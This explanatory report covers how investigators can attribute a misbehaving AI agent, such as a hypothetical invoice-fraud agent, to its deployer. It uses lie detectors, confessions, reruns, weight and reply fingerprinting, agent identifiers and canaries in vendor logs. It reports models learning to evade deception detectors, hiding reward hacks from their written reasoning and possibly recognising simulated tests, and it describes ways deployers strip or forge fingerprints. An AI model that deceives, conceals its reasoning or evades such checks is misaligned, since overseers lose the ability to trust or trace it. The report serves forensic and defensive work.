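None of the models that Cooney and colleagues tested had learned to defeat a particular detector. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) studies models trained with rewards that depended partly on whether a detector flagged their answers. Such a model can earn more reward by becoming honest or by learning to lie in ways the detector misses.

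Which one it learns depends partly on how far the training lets it drift from the original model. With a detector that caught about 68 per cent of lies, the share of deceptive answers reached 95 per cent without a penalty for drifting and fell to about 25 per cent with a strong one. The penalty helped because it kept the model close to an honest original, but a hostile deployer would have no reason to include such a penalty.

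*Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that simple detectors that read a model's internal activity can catch 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers before the model is trained against them. An investigator therefore can't assume that a detector's published accuracy holds for a model that the deployer may have trained against it. A private detector might be safer because the deployer couldn't have trained against it, but it could still share the weaknesses of a public one.

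Another approach is to train the model to report on itself in a "confession". OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second report after its main answer. The report covers which instructions applied, whether the model followed each one, and any doubts. During training, a separate model scores the report only for honesty, so admitting to a broken rule doesn't lower the main answer's score. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4 per cent of all cases. Those include cases where the model behaved well, so the share of actual violations it failed to admit was higher. OpenAI attributes almost all of these failures to genuine confusion.

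Such a report would help an investigator because it should list any order to name Tolvane among the agent's instructions. But the method needs a model trained to confess, and OpenAI has tested it only on a small scale. In one experiment, OpenAI trained a model with a weak judge, and the model learned to fool the judge in its main answers while its confessions became more accurate. This is encouraging, but a deployer who controls the weights could reward false confessions directly, which is a much harder test. An agent with a planted belief would also have nothing to confess, because it has broken no instruction.

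### How far to trust written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In the comparison by Cooney and colleagues, the most accurate detector on models trained to lie was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read both the reasoning and the reply and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The test favoured it because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. One model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing this, and then denied it in its reply.

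A similar line about Tolvane in a seized transcript would be stronger evidence than a probe's score. The absence of such a line means much less, partly because a model may not be able to report why it gave an answer. Hopkins and colleagues showed models questions in which a star marked the correct answer, then put the star next to a wrong one. The models often chose the starred answer and justified it with arguments about the subject, without mentioning the star. The researchers suggest that the process that writes the explanation may have no information about what caused the choice. An agent that picked up Tolvane's name from the letterhead of a stolen document could likewise give a sensible but mistaken explanation for naming Tolvane.

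Training can also make the reasoning less revealing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any product, in which a penalty for reward hacks, shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. During the run, signs of these shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words associated with them became 61 per cent rarer in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

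If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The increase was therefore in shortcuts that a reader of the reasoning would miss. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to mention them less. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

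Google did this by accident, but a hostile deployer with the weights could do it deliberately and penalise any mention of a real name. The silence would not necessarily mean that anyone had tampered with the model, since more than a tenth of the shortcuts went unmentioned at the start of the run.

Written reasoning will probably become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training and some design changes improve how well models perform without writing any reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can improve how well they control what they write in it. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Some models already have a lot of control over their reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng,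 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a test of this control, although nobody knew it at release because the test did not yet exist. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

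### Withholding facts the investigator already knows

An investigator can also test an account without judging whether the agent is honest. Psychologists who study police interviews developed a method called the strategic use of evidence. The interviewer withholds some of the evidence, asks the suspect for a full account, and then asks questions that rule out innocent explanations before revealing the evidence. A guilty suspect who doesn't know what the police have is likely to contradict it. In an experiment that Hartwig and colleagues published in 2006, police trainees who had learned the method told liars from truth-tellers about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for untrained colleagues.

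A contradiction in an agent's account shows that part of the account is false. It isn't evidence of guilt, because the agent may be mistaken or repeating what somebody planted rather than lying.

In the Tolvane case, suppose the investigators have three facts from outside organisations:

- The hosting company first started the agent's machine on 2 May.
- The agent's account downloaded a list of hospital suppliers from a public website on 3 May.
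- The first fake invoice reached a supplier on 4 May.

They check that none of these facts appears in the agent's files, cut off its internet access, and question 50 fresh copies. They ask how long the agent has worked for Tolvane, what its first job was, and where it got the supplier list. Forty-seven copies say the agent started in January by scheduling lorries, and that Tolvane's accounts department sent the list in April.

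Before mentioning the dates, the investigators ask whether the agent has ever run on another machine and whether the list could have come from anywhere else. Most of the copies answer no to both. Without these questions, the agent could later say that Tolvane had moved it to a new machine in May, and the investigators would not know whether it had made this up to fit the evidence.

The account now conflicts with two of the outside records. The copies agree so closely that the story probably comes from a file rather than invention. The investigators find it in a single memory note that describes four months of work, but they find no daily logs of that work. It looks as though someone wrote a history for the agent before starting it. But Tolvane might instead have moved an existing agent and copied over only a summary of its work, in which case the agent was wrong about the move. Tolvane's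 records could help settle which happened.

The method works only with facts that the agent would have come across if its account were true and couldn't easily guess. A date that is wrong by a day means very little, since the agent may be working from a summary. A correct answer may also mean little. The agent could describe every fake invoice accurately and still be wrong about who ordered them, because it sent the invoices itself and would know their details no matter who deployed it.

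A careful deployer can defeat the method by making the cover story mostly true. If the deployer had broken into Tolvane's systems in January and run the agent there, the dates would fit and the outside records would also point to Tolvane.

### Running the agent again with one thing changed

The second check is to change one element of the agent's situation, rerun it many times and see what it does differently. In 2026, researchers in model forensics, the study of why a model did something, used this approach on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. They asked it to improve a company's pitch to investors. One file in the model's folder revealed that the company's main client was using the product to watch and target an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65 per cent of runs, the model put a warning in the e-mail to investors.

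When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something harmless, the warnings stopped. Removing only the ethical concerns reduced them to 35 per cent, a much larger drop than from any other single change. Removing several concerns together reduced them to about 3 per cent. The model's own explanations were less helpful because they listed many motives at once, and the most frequently listed motive did not have the largest effect.

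Investigators can use the same method on a name in an agent's files, replacing the name to see whether anything besides the agent's answer depends on it. Suppose they run the invoice agent in a sealed copy of its machine with a simulated mail server. They run it 40 times with its original files and 40 times with "Tolvane Freight" changed everywhere to "Brissick Tiles", a company that doesn't exist. They then run it another 40 times with Tolvane's name restored and the supplier list removed. At the end of each run, they ask the agent who it works for.

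| Files | Names Tolvane | Names Brissick | Sends fake invoices to hospital suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38 | 0 | 37 |
| Tolvane changed to Brissick | 0 | 37 | 36 |
| Supplier list removed | 38 | 0 | 2 |

Tolvane's name in the instructions determines what the agent says about its employer but has no visible effect on the fraud, which depends on the supplier list. One would expect this if somebody had added the name only for investigators to find. It doesn't clear Tolvane, because a real deployer might also mention the company in the instructions without the task depending on it. If the agent had stopped billing Tolvane's own customers when the name was there and started again when it was gone, that would have suggested that the instructions served Tolvane's interests. The investigators would do better to find out who downloaded the list and who controls the bank account on the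 invoices.

The difference between 37 and 36 is meaningless, and with 40 runs per group the investigators could easily miss a real change of ten percentage points. They also need the exact version of the model that ran the agent.

A change may also affect more than the investigator intended. Replacing a haulage company with "Brissick Tiles" changes the kind of business as well as the name, so a difference could come from either. Using several invented names, including some for haulage companies, would help separate the two. Two causes can also hide each other's effects. In the experiment with Kimi, moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but after the researchers removed several other concerns, it lowered the rate of warnings from 18 to 13 per cent.

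The agent may also notice that its surroundings are artificial. In fewer than 10 per cent of runs, Kimi wrote that it might be in a test, and it behaved much the same in those runs as in the others. But a criminal's agent told to look out for investigators could stop sending invoices as soon as it recognised the simulated mail server. Investigators should therefore first check that the agent still commits the fraud in the simulation with its original files, as Kimi did in 37 of the 40 runs here.

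## Identifying the model from its weights or its replies

To rerun the invoice agent, an investigator has to know which model it used. The agent's own answer is unreliable. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models to identify themselves in *CAPTA*, and only 8 per cent of the answers gave the exact model. A fingerprint is usually more reliable because it is based on the model's weights or patterns in its replies, but it can identify only the model or one of its ancestors, not an account.

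Knowing the model still narrows the search in some cases. If only one company sells the model, the investigator knows whom to ask for logs. If a developer has shared a private model with a dozen partners, a match points to those partners, the developer and anyone who stole a copy. A rare fine-tune, a version someone trained further on their own material, can lead to the person who made or published it.

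A match can suddenly become less useful for identifying the deployer if the model's weights leak. In 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. The French developer Mistral had shared this internal model privately with early users, as Nasery, Contente and colleagues recount in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025). Before the upload, an agent running on the model would have pointed to Mistral or one of those users, but afterwards anyone with enough hardware could have deployed it. The investigator therefore also needs to know when the agent began using the model.

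### Comparing two sets of weights

An examiner who holds the weights can start by hashing each file and looking for the same hash among published models. An exact match identifies the model. If the deployer has trained the model further, the hashes will differ even if most of the weights have barely changed. The examiner then has to work out whether the remaining similarity to a published model's weights could be a coincidence.

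In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models had separate starting points. Developers set a new model's weights to random numbers before training it. Two models count as independent if they began with separate random numbers, even if both learned from the same text. A fine-tuned model is not independent of its parent, because it began with the parent's finished weights.

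Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, small components that respond to different patterns in the input. Their order is arbitrary. The unit most like unit 12 in one model could be unit 7,000 in another, unless one model inherited its units from the other. The test takes the same layer from both models and pairs each unit in the first with one in the second, so that the paired weights are as similar as possible overall. It then measures whether the partners are in the same order:

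r = 1 − 6 × Σ(πᵢ − i)² ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units, i is a unit's position in the first model, and πᵢ is its partner's position in the second. Suppose there are five units. If their partners are in positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, every difference is zero and r is 1. If the partners are in positions 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 26 and r is −0.3.

Five units would be too few to prove much, but each layer of Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 units. The test converts r into a p-value, the chance of seeing a match at least this strong if the models were independent, then combines the p-values from all the layers.

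Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design, or 210 pairs. The p-values were negligible for all 69 related pairs, even though one of the related models had undergone further training equal to more than a third of its parent's original training. The researchers also trained two models on the same data with the same method but different random starting weights, and the test did not identify them as related. Among larger models, it linked the leaked Mistral model to Meta's Llama 2-70B.

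A deployer could defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't affect the model's replies. The researchers designed a second test that pairs the two models' units twice, once with each of two sets of weights that have to stay in the same order for the model to work. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. It also still recognised a model after the researchers replaced the main part of one layer and retrained that part from scratch, which they tried on each of the model's 32 layers in turn.

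Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, avoid the shuffling problem differently, by using the weights to calculate quantities that shuffling doesn't change. They report fewer false matches than earlier methods and good results after fine-tuning and pruning (removing parts of a model to make it smaller).

Neither of the tests by Zhu and colleagues can distinguish a model's parent from its sibling. If an agent's weights match Llama 2, its deployer may have started from Llama 2 or from any of the many models that other people have made from it. To find the closest relative, an examiner has to collect those models and compare each one with the agent, and the collection will not include private models.

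### What fine-tuning reveals about its author

Once the examiner knows the parent model, comparing it with the captured model can reveal something about the later training. Comparing the weights shows which layers changed. To learn the subject of the training, the examiner can run the same ordinary text through both models and compare their internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes traces of that subject in models trained on a narrow one.

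In the invoice case, the traces might suggest that the training text was about hospital purchasing and mostly in Dutch. That would help investigators decide where to look, but it wouldn't identify anyone. The deployer may also have downloaded a fine-tune someone else made for an honest purpose. A broader mix of training text should make the traces harder to read, as it did in the secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues built.

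If investigators already suspect a company, they can test whether the model was trained on the company's private documents. Models tend to give higher probability to text from their training, so investigators could compare the probabilities the model gives to the real documents and to similar ones it can't have been trained on. Clearly higher probabilities for the real documents would suggest that whoever trained the model had access to them. That could be the company, but it could also be a thief or a former employee.

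### Recognising a known model from its replies

An investigator who can only chat with the model has to identify it from its replies. *LLMmap* (2024) was the first method to identify the exact version of a language model inside an application. It sends a fixed set of questions chosen to bring out differences between models, then gives the answers to a classifier trained on many models' replies. The method is less useful for finding which model another was derived from. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested it on 22 derived models, LLMmap ranked the true parent first for only five of them and in the top three for 11.

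Yan and colleagues use multiple-choice questions with no right answer. When they asked models to choose an African animal, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the elephant in 18 of 20 trials, while GPT-5.6 Luna always chose the giraffe and Kimi K2.6 always chose the lion. The method first records how often each known model gives each answer. It then gives every candidate a score:

score = sum of log(probability that this model gives the observed answer)

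The candidate with the highest score is the best match. The researchers add one to each count so that a single unusual answer can't rule a model out. With that adjustment, the answer "elephant" is 19 times as likely from Claude Sonnet 5 as from either of the other two. With ten such questions, the researchers identified the right model out of 25 in 99 per cent of trials.

The researchers also presented the questions to working agents as the kind of check a website uses to keep out bots. None of the agents refused to answer. The method identified the model 94.1 per cent of the time from ten answers and 99.7 per cent from 30. It identified Claude Sonnet 5 inside OpenClaw only 67.1 per cent of the time from ten answers. OpenClaw warns its model not to trust outside content, which may have changed the model's choices.

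A model outside the reference collection is a bigger problem for an investigator. In a test with 20 known models and five unknown ones, the method flagged 89.9 per cent of the unknown cases but also wrongly rejected about 5 per cent of the known ones. It would therefore misidentify about one in ten unknown cases as some other model. Yan and colleagues add that a fine-tuned model may look like a different model if its preferences have changed enough, so a failed match doesn't rule out a common parent.

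Other methods use an agent's behavior. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies the model behind a browsing agent from the clicks, scrolls and keypresses that a website can record. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) does something similar for coding agents and can also indicate that a model is not among those on file.

An agent's writing style can help identify its model even when the agent has been told to lie about it. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that asked agents for their model's name and made them explain their requests in writing. The researchers compared short sequences of characters in these explanations with samples from known models. When they told six models to give a false name, the share of runs with a correct declared name fell from 95 to 8 per cent, but the accuracy of the writing test fell only from 81 to 77 per cent. The accuracy of their combined method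 also fell to 8 per cent, because it used the writing only when the agent gave no believable name. An investigator who suspects concealment would do better to ignore the declared name and rely on the writing.

The 81 per cent came from a favourable test, in which the reference samples covered every model, harness and task. In the main evaluation, writing alone identified the model in only 36 to 54 per cent of runs, depending on the service and whether the task or harness was new.

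The same team also fingerprinted harnesses. Some harnesses hide passwords and keys from the model, each by its own rules. The decoy leaked three credentials in different formats and recorded which one the agent used and whether any part was missing. It also left a request unanswered for 150 seconds to see when the harness timed out. These and similar signs identified the right harness, out of four, in 92 per cent of runs. Identifying the harness can help investigators link two attacks or predict which files they will find on a seized machine, but the harnesses in the test are popular products with many users.

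### Testing for a parent model

If the agent's model is a fine-tune that nobody has on file, an investigator can test whether it behaves like a suspected parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give several models the same unfinished sentences and count how often they choose the same next token. Unrelated models also agree often. Among the original models in one of the paper's two collections, the average pair agreed on 33 per cent of prompts, and the closest pair on 64 per cent. High agreement with the suspected parent is therefore weak evidence until the investigator compares it with the agreement between the agent's model and unrelated "control" models.

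Suppose an investigator sends 1,000 unfinished sentences, such as "On the top shelf she found an old", to an agent's model, the suspected parent and three controls. Sentences with an obvious ending would be useless, because every model would complete them in the same way. The results are:

| Model | Same next token as the agent's model (of 1,000) | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected parent | 580 | | |
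| Control A | 410 | 7.6 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Control B | 360 | 9.9 | 3 × 10⁻²³ |
| Control C | 330 | 11.2 | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁹ |

The z value measures how far the parent's result is from each control's, allowing for chance:

z = (a − b) ÷ √(2 × m × (1 − m) ÷ n)

In this formula, *a* is the share of prompts on which the suspected parent agrees with the agent's model, *b* is the control's share, *m* is the average of the two, and *n* is the number of prompts. For control A, the result is 0.17 ÷ 0.0224, or 7.6. If the parent were no closer to the agent's model than control A, a gap this large would occur about once in 70 trillion tests.

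The suspected parent has to beat every control. Making three comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so the smallest p-value has to be below 0.017, the next below 0.025 and the largest below 0.05. All three are well below their thresholds.

Suppose the investigator adds a fourth control, trained on much the same text as the suspected parent, and it agrees with the agent's model on 550 prompts. The p-value for that comparison is 0.09, so the test no longer supports the suspected parent. If the investigator sends 3,000 prompts and the agreement rates stay the same, the p-value falls to 0.01 and the test supports the suspected parent again. More prompts make it clearer that a small gap is real, but they can't show whether the gap comes from ancestry or from similar training text.

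Nikolić and colleagues saw this effect. On the more varied of their two collections, the test traced 56 per cent of derived models to their parents with 500 prompts and 77 per cent with 2,000, but the share of positive results that were correct fell from 95 to 92 per cent. The choice of controls mattered much more than the number of prompts. With only four random controls on the same collection, fewer than 10 per cent of positive results were correct.

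When the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, almost every positive result was correct. But they had chosen the false parents at random, and a real investigator is more likely to confuse two closely related models. Their models were also small, with at most about 4 billion parameters. A working agent is harder to test because its system prompt may make it discuss an unfinished sentence instead of completing it. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test, allows for differences in how people deploy a model but assumes that nobody has changed the model or its interface to evade the test.

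### Using the order of the training data

Similar training text is less of a problem for a test based on the order of that text during training. Language models retain recent training text slightly better than earlier text. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) test whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to passages that appeared later in a developer's training data. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an independent model should show no such pattern, even if it was trained on exactly the same text.

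The correlation is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes convincing over enough passages. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tunes of open models, including some made by averaging the weights of several others. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. Some of the weakest results came from small models that further training had badly damaged. The test also suggested that a widely used research model was trained on a different version of its dataset than its documentation states.

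A second version needs only text the model has written, so it suits cases where victims have kept an agent's messages but nobody can reach the agent. The developer repeats the last part of the original training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the original model assigns the messages a higher probability than the retrained copies do. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model and only two copies, the median p-value was about 0.001, although results varied widely. Searching the training data for matching phrases requires no retraining but needs at least several hundred thousand tokens from the model. Both methods require the training order, which most developers keep private, so the developer would have to run the test or disclose part of the order.

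### Fingerprints that developers insert

The fingerprints described so far arise naturally. A developer can also add one by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret question. Anyone who knows the question can then check a suspect model with a single message. Another kind of added fingerprint, called a watermark, makes the model favour certain word patterns on particular subjects, and a test can detect these patterns across many replies. A developer who shares a private model with ten partners could put a different mark in each copy. If an agent were running on one of these copies, the mark would identify the partner whose copy it was, though not necessarily who was using it.

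Further training can erase these marks. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) tested three models after further training on chat data. Two older types of secret reply worked 0 to 40 per cent of the time, while the paper's own watermark worked every time. The watermark also survived pruning and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

Fingerprints survive accidental damage more easily than a host's deliberate attempts to remove them. Nasery and colleagues attacked ten fingerprinting schemes using the access of a host who runs the model and controls its replies. They blocked between 94 and 100 per cent of checks on nine of the schemes and 65 per cent on the tenth, a watermark, while keeping the models useful to ordinary users. A failed check is therefore very weak evidence that a hostile deployer isn't using the fingerprinted model.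 An examiner with the weights is in a stronger position, because most of these attacks alter text on its way into or out of the model, and the examiner can run the model without those alterations.

Natural fingerprints in the weights are probably harder to remove, since the deployer would have to change much of the model without ruining it, but researchers have tested them less against determined opponents. Zhu and colleagues call the adversary in their retraining experiment only "somewhat strong". *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists fingerprint removal among the field's understudied problems.

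### Models that learned from other models

Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can give a model two plausible origins. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, started with the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and was then trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Comparing weights should lead to Qwen, but the way the model reasons may look more like DeepSeek's.

*AttnDiff* (2026) tested this model and three other distilled models with a fingerprint based on their internal activity. All four still closely matched the models whose weights they started from, with similarity scores of at least 0.987. Zhu and colleagues' test would count the student and teacher as independent because it looks only for inherited weights. Both results are valid, but an investigator has to know which kind of ancestry a test detects.

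Confusing the agent's model with the model whose answers trained it could send the investigator to the wrong company. Suppose an agent writes like Claude because its model learned from Claude's answers, but the deployer runs that model on their own hardware. Anthropic would then have no log of the agent's calls. It might have a record of the account that collected the answers, but that customer may have publicly released the model trained on them months before the deployer downloaded it.

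Developers can prepare for this by marking their model's answers. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), a teacher model produces text with a hidden statistical pattern, and a test looks for signs of that pattern in student models trained on the text. This could show that a student learned from a particular teacher, but again not who deployed the student.

### Forged and misleading matches

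A deployer who wants to blame someone else can try to fake a fingerprint. Replies are easiest to fake, because the deployer can train a model to imitate another's answers or have the harness pass certain questions to a different model. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) warns of such spoofing in paid model services, where a cheap model could pass for an expensive one. Repeating the test at different times, with questions that look like the agent's ordinary work, would make a simple switch between models harder to hide.

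*iSeal* (2025) also points out that anyone with a copy of the weights can falsely claim to have made a model that has only a natural fingerprint. It proposes a mark that depends on a private key, which the developer uses during training. This protects the developer's claim to the model, but the mark stays in every copy and fine-tune. If a criminal downloads a marked model, the mark will correctly identify the developer, who may have had nothing to do with the crime.

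Two independent models are very unlikely to match by chance in the weight comparison. But a match with an open model doesn't show who deployed the agent, because anyone can download the weights. A deployer who wanted to implicate a small company could use a fine-tune that the company had published. The comparison would correctly identify the model, but investigators would be wrong to treat the company as the deployer.

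## Agent identifiers, and tracing an agent to a vendor account

Once an investigator has identified the model and its vendor, they still have to find the deployer's account, which may be one of millions. They can trace it through a credential the agent carries, or the vendor can search its records for a session that the investigator describes. A credential is quicker to check, but it works only if the deployer agreed to use one before anything went wrong.

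### What an identifier contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session. The paper compares this identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which distinguishes one Boeing 747 from all the others and leads to its maintenance history. In the basic version, one part of the identifier names the system and another names the instance. The identifier comes with links to a description of the system, a database of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that this instance started or that started it.

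The vendor would issue a new identifier whenever a customer opened a session. The identifier wouldn't have to include the deployer's name. A website might see only a string of characters, while the vendor kept a record linking that string to an account. An investigator with the string could then ask the vendor to look up that session instead of searching all of them.

Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that starts several helpers, possibly through different vendors, to make scam calls. The telephone company stores each helper's identifier with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police obtain a warrant for the vendors' logs and use them to trace the helpers to the original agent and its user. The police might get the same result by tracing internet addresses, so Chan and colleagues claim only that identifiers could save time.

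Identifiers can also lead to the wrong person. A scammer could invent one in a vendor's name or copy a genuine one from somebody else's agent. Checking for the vendor's digital signature would expose an invented identifier, but a copied one would still carry a valid signature. Preventing such reuse requires a technical link between the identifier and the particular messages the agent sends. Chan and colleagues warn that people who lack the expertise to point out flaws in the system could be falsely accused, and advise against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence.

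### How a website checks a signed request

Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard that lets agents sign their requests to websites. It relies on pairs of keys: the agent signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the procedure:

1. The company or person running the agent publishes its public keys at a web address.
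2. The agent signs part of each request, including the name of the website it is contacting and the address of its public keys. It also states when the signature expires.
3. The website gets the public keys from that address, or uses a copy it already has, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can use the address to recognise the agent on later visits.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major say it doesn't show who operates the agent or whether the agent is harmless. The deployer can also abandon one address and set up another, because the standard is for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

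The address can still help an investigator. If it appears in two victims' logs, the same agent or service probably contacted both. The domain's registrar may have a customer record. If the address belongs to a vendor that runs agents for its customers, the investigator can ask that vendor about the session.

An agent's signature must cover the website's name, but the agent can choose whether to sign the page address and the request's contents too. If it signs only the name, anyone who gets hold of a signed request can attach its signature to a different request to the same website until the signature expires, so a valid signature on a harmful request doesn't prove that the agent sent that request. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

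### From the agent to the person who authorised it

Web Bot Auth doesn't cover delegation, in which a person authorizes an agent to act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding this kind of delegation to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "sign in with" buttons.

Suppose a chemist wants an agent to order laboratory glassware. She logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token (a small digital record) about her. She registers the agent, which gets its own token. She signs a delegation token that refers to both and states what the agent may do and when its authority ends. The shop checks all three tokens before it accepts the order.

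The shop's records would then show that an agent placed the order on the chemist's behalf. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that agents currently often act as their users in a way that outside services can't detect. In that case, the shop would see an ordinary login, and an investigator couldn't tell from it whether the chemist or her agent had placed the order.

If the agent starts helpers, investigators need a record connecting each one to the agent that started it. A vendor can create that record when the vendor itself starts the helper. But Chan and colleagues point out that a user can break the connection by manually copying the text of one session into a new one.

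The chain is also only as reliable as the identity provider's check on the person. South and colleagues would accept a link to an e-mail account, which someone can open under a false name, although they allow stronger forms of identity too. Even when the name is verified, the delegation shows only what the person authorised. If the chemist's agent started harassing the shop's staff, her token for buying glassware wouldn't show that she had ordered the harassment.

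### Deployers who refuse to identify themselves

The main weakness of identifiers is that a malicious deployer doesn't have to present one. Supporters reply that services can refuse agents without one. A telephone company could require an identifier before connecting an agent's calls, and a bank could require one for large transfers.

Refusing unidentified agents works best for services that only agents use. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that other services would have more difficulty because ordinary software doesn't have identifiers, and extending them to all programs may not be feasible. An agent that controls a web browser can also look much like a human visitor, so a shop that wanted to exclude unidentified agents might have to make every customer prove they were human. Chan and colleagues suggest giving unidentified agents limited access rather than none.

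A strict rule would also give criminals more reason to steal or borrow identifiers. Identifiers will probably help attribution most when an agent has strayed from an honest deployer's instructions, because that deployer had no reason to avoid registering.

Large internet companies have begun to adopt the draft standard. According to Fingerprint's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide from a company that sells bot detection, the infrastructure companies Cloudflare, AWS and Akamai support it, and OpenAI, Browserbase and Manus sign their agents' requests. Payment companies have their own systems. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol that ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a transaction, and a Visa protocol that lets merchants authenticate agents. A fraudster who needs to be paid would find checks like these harder to avoid than checks on ordinary web pages.

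Government work is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a possible NIST project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. The project would start with agents inside organisations and might later cover those from untrusted outside sources, which are the agents an investigator is most likely to need help with. The proposal drew more than 600 responses, and the November listing for Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) still described the project as planned. In August, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the US government had no unified system across its agencies for identifying agents. Few agents carry an identifier, so the lack of one on a captured agent is hardly evidence of bad intent.

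### Searching a vendor's logs for a canary

The method proposed by Chocron and colleagues doesn't need the deployer's cooperation. It uses canaries, pieces of distinctive content that the agent reads and passes to its model, so that they end up in the vendor's logs:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, which works out what kind of content the agent reads.
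2. The authorised party draws up a list of *n* possible signals, picks *k* of them at random and keeps the choice secret.
3. It works the chosen signals into something the agent will read, and notes when the agent reads it.
4. It sends the chosen signals, a narrow time window and a threshold, *m*, to each participating vendor.
5. Each vendor searches the sessions active in that window and returns those whose input contains at least *m* of the *k* signals.

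The vendor can then investigate the account or return the result for use in a legal process. It doesn't show the authorised party anyone else's conversations.

If the agent answers messages, the investigator can use the time of the message containing the signals. Otherwise, the investigator can leave the signals where they expect the agent to go, perhaps in a file that triggers an alert when opened. If they guess the location wrong, the agent never reads the signals, so there is no timestamp to search for and nobody comes under suspicion.

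If the deployer isn't trying to hide, one exact piece of text, such as the made-up reference code "RMA-7T4Q19" in a support message, is enough to trace the agent to a vendor account. In tests, Chocron and colleagues recovered every one of these exact-text canaries that reached the model. The software that prepared web pages for the agent removed some canaries before they reached the model. It removed hidden fields more often than filenames or visible text.

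A hostile deployer can defeat an exact-text canary by using software to paraphrase everything before the model reads it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use canaries based on meaning, such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech or the purpose of a web page, which usually survive paraphrasing. The vendor detects them by running a classifier on either the text or the model's internal activity.

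One such signal would identify nobody, because many callers are angry, but the combination makes the session distinctive. The conversation tests used a list of 30 signals, and there are 142,506 ways to choose five of them. The researchers left out properties that were unusually rare or common in 500 ordinary examples, and favoured information the agent would need for its task. A deployer who knew the whole list but not the chosen five would have to remove 28 of the 30 properties from everything the agent read to be certain of staying below a threshold of three.

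### How well the search works

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on artificial conversations, on real web pages, and on an agent attacking practice websites. The table gives results with five signals. In general paraphrasing, the rewriter changes the wording without any information about the signals. In targeted rewriting, the rewriter has the full list and tries to change every listed property it finds.

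| Setting | Threshold | Marked sessions found | After general paraphrasing | After targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Web pages held up well against rewriting because they repeat their purpose in menus, headings and text, and a rewriter is likely to miss some of these mentions. A conversation is shorter and expresses each signal in fewer places, so a scam agent that talks to its victims would be among the hardest to trace if its deployer used targeted rewriting.

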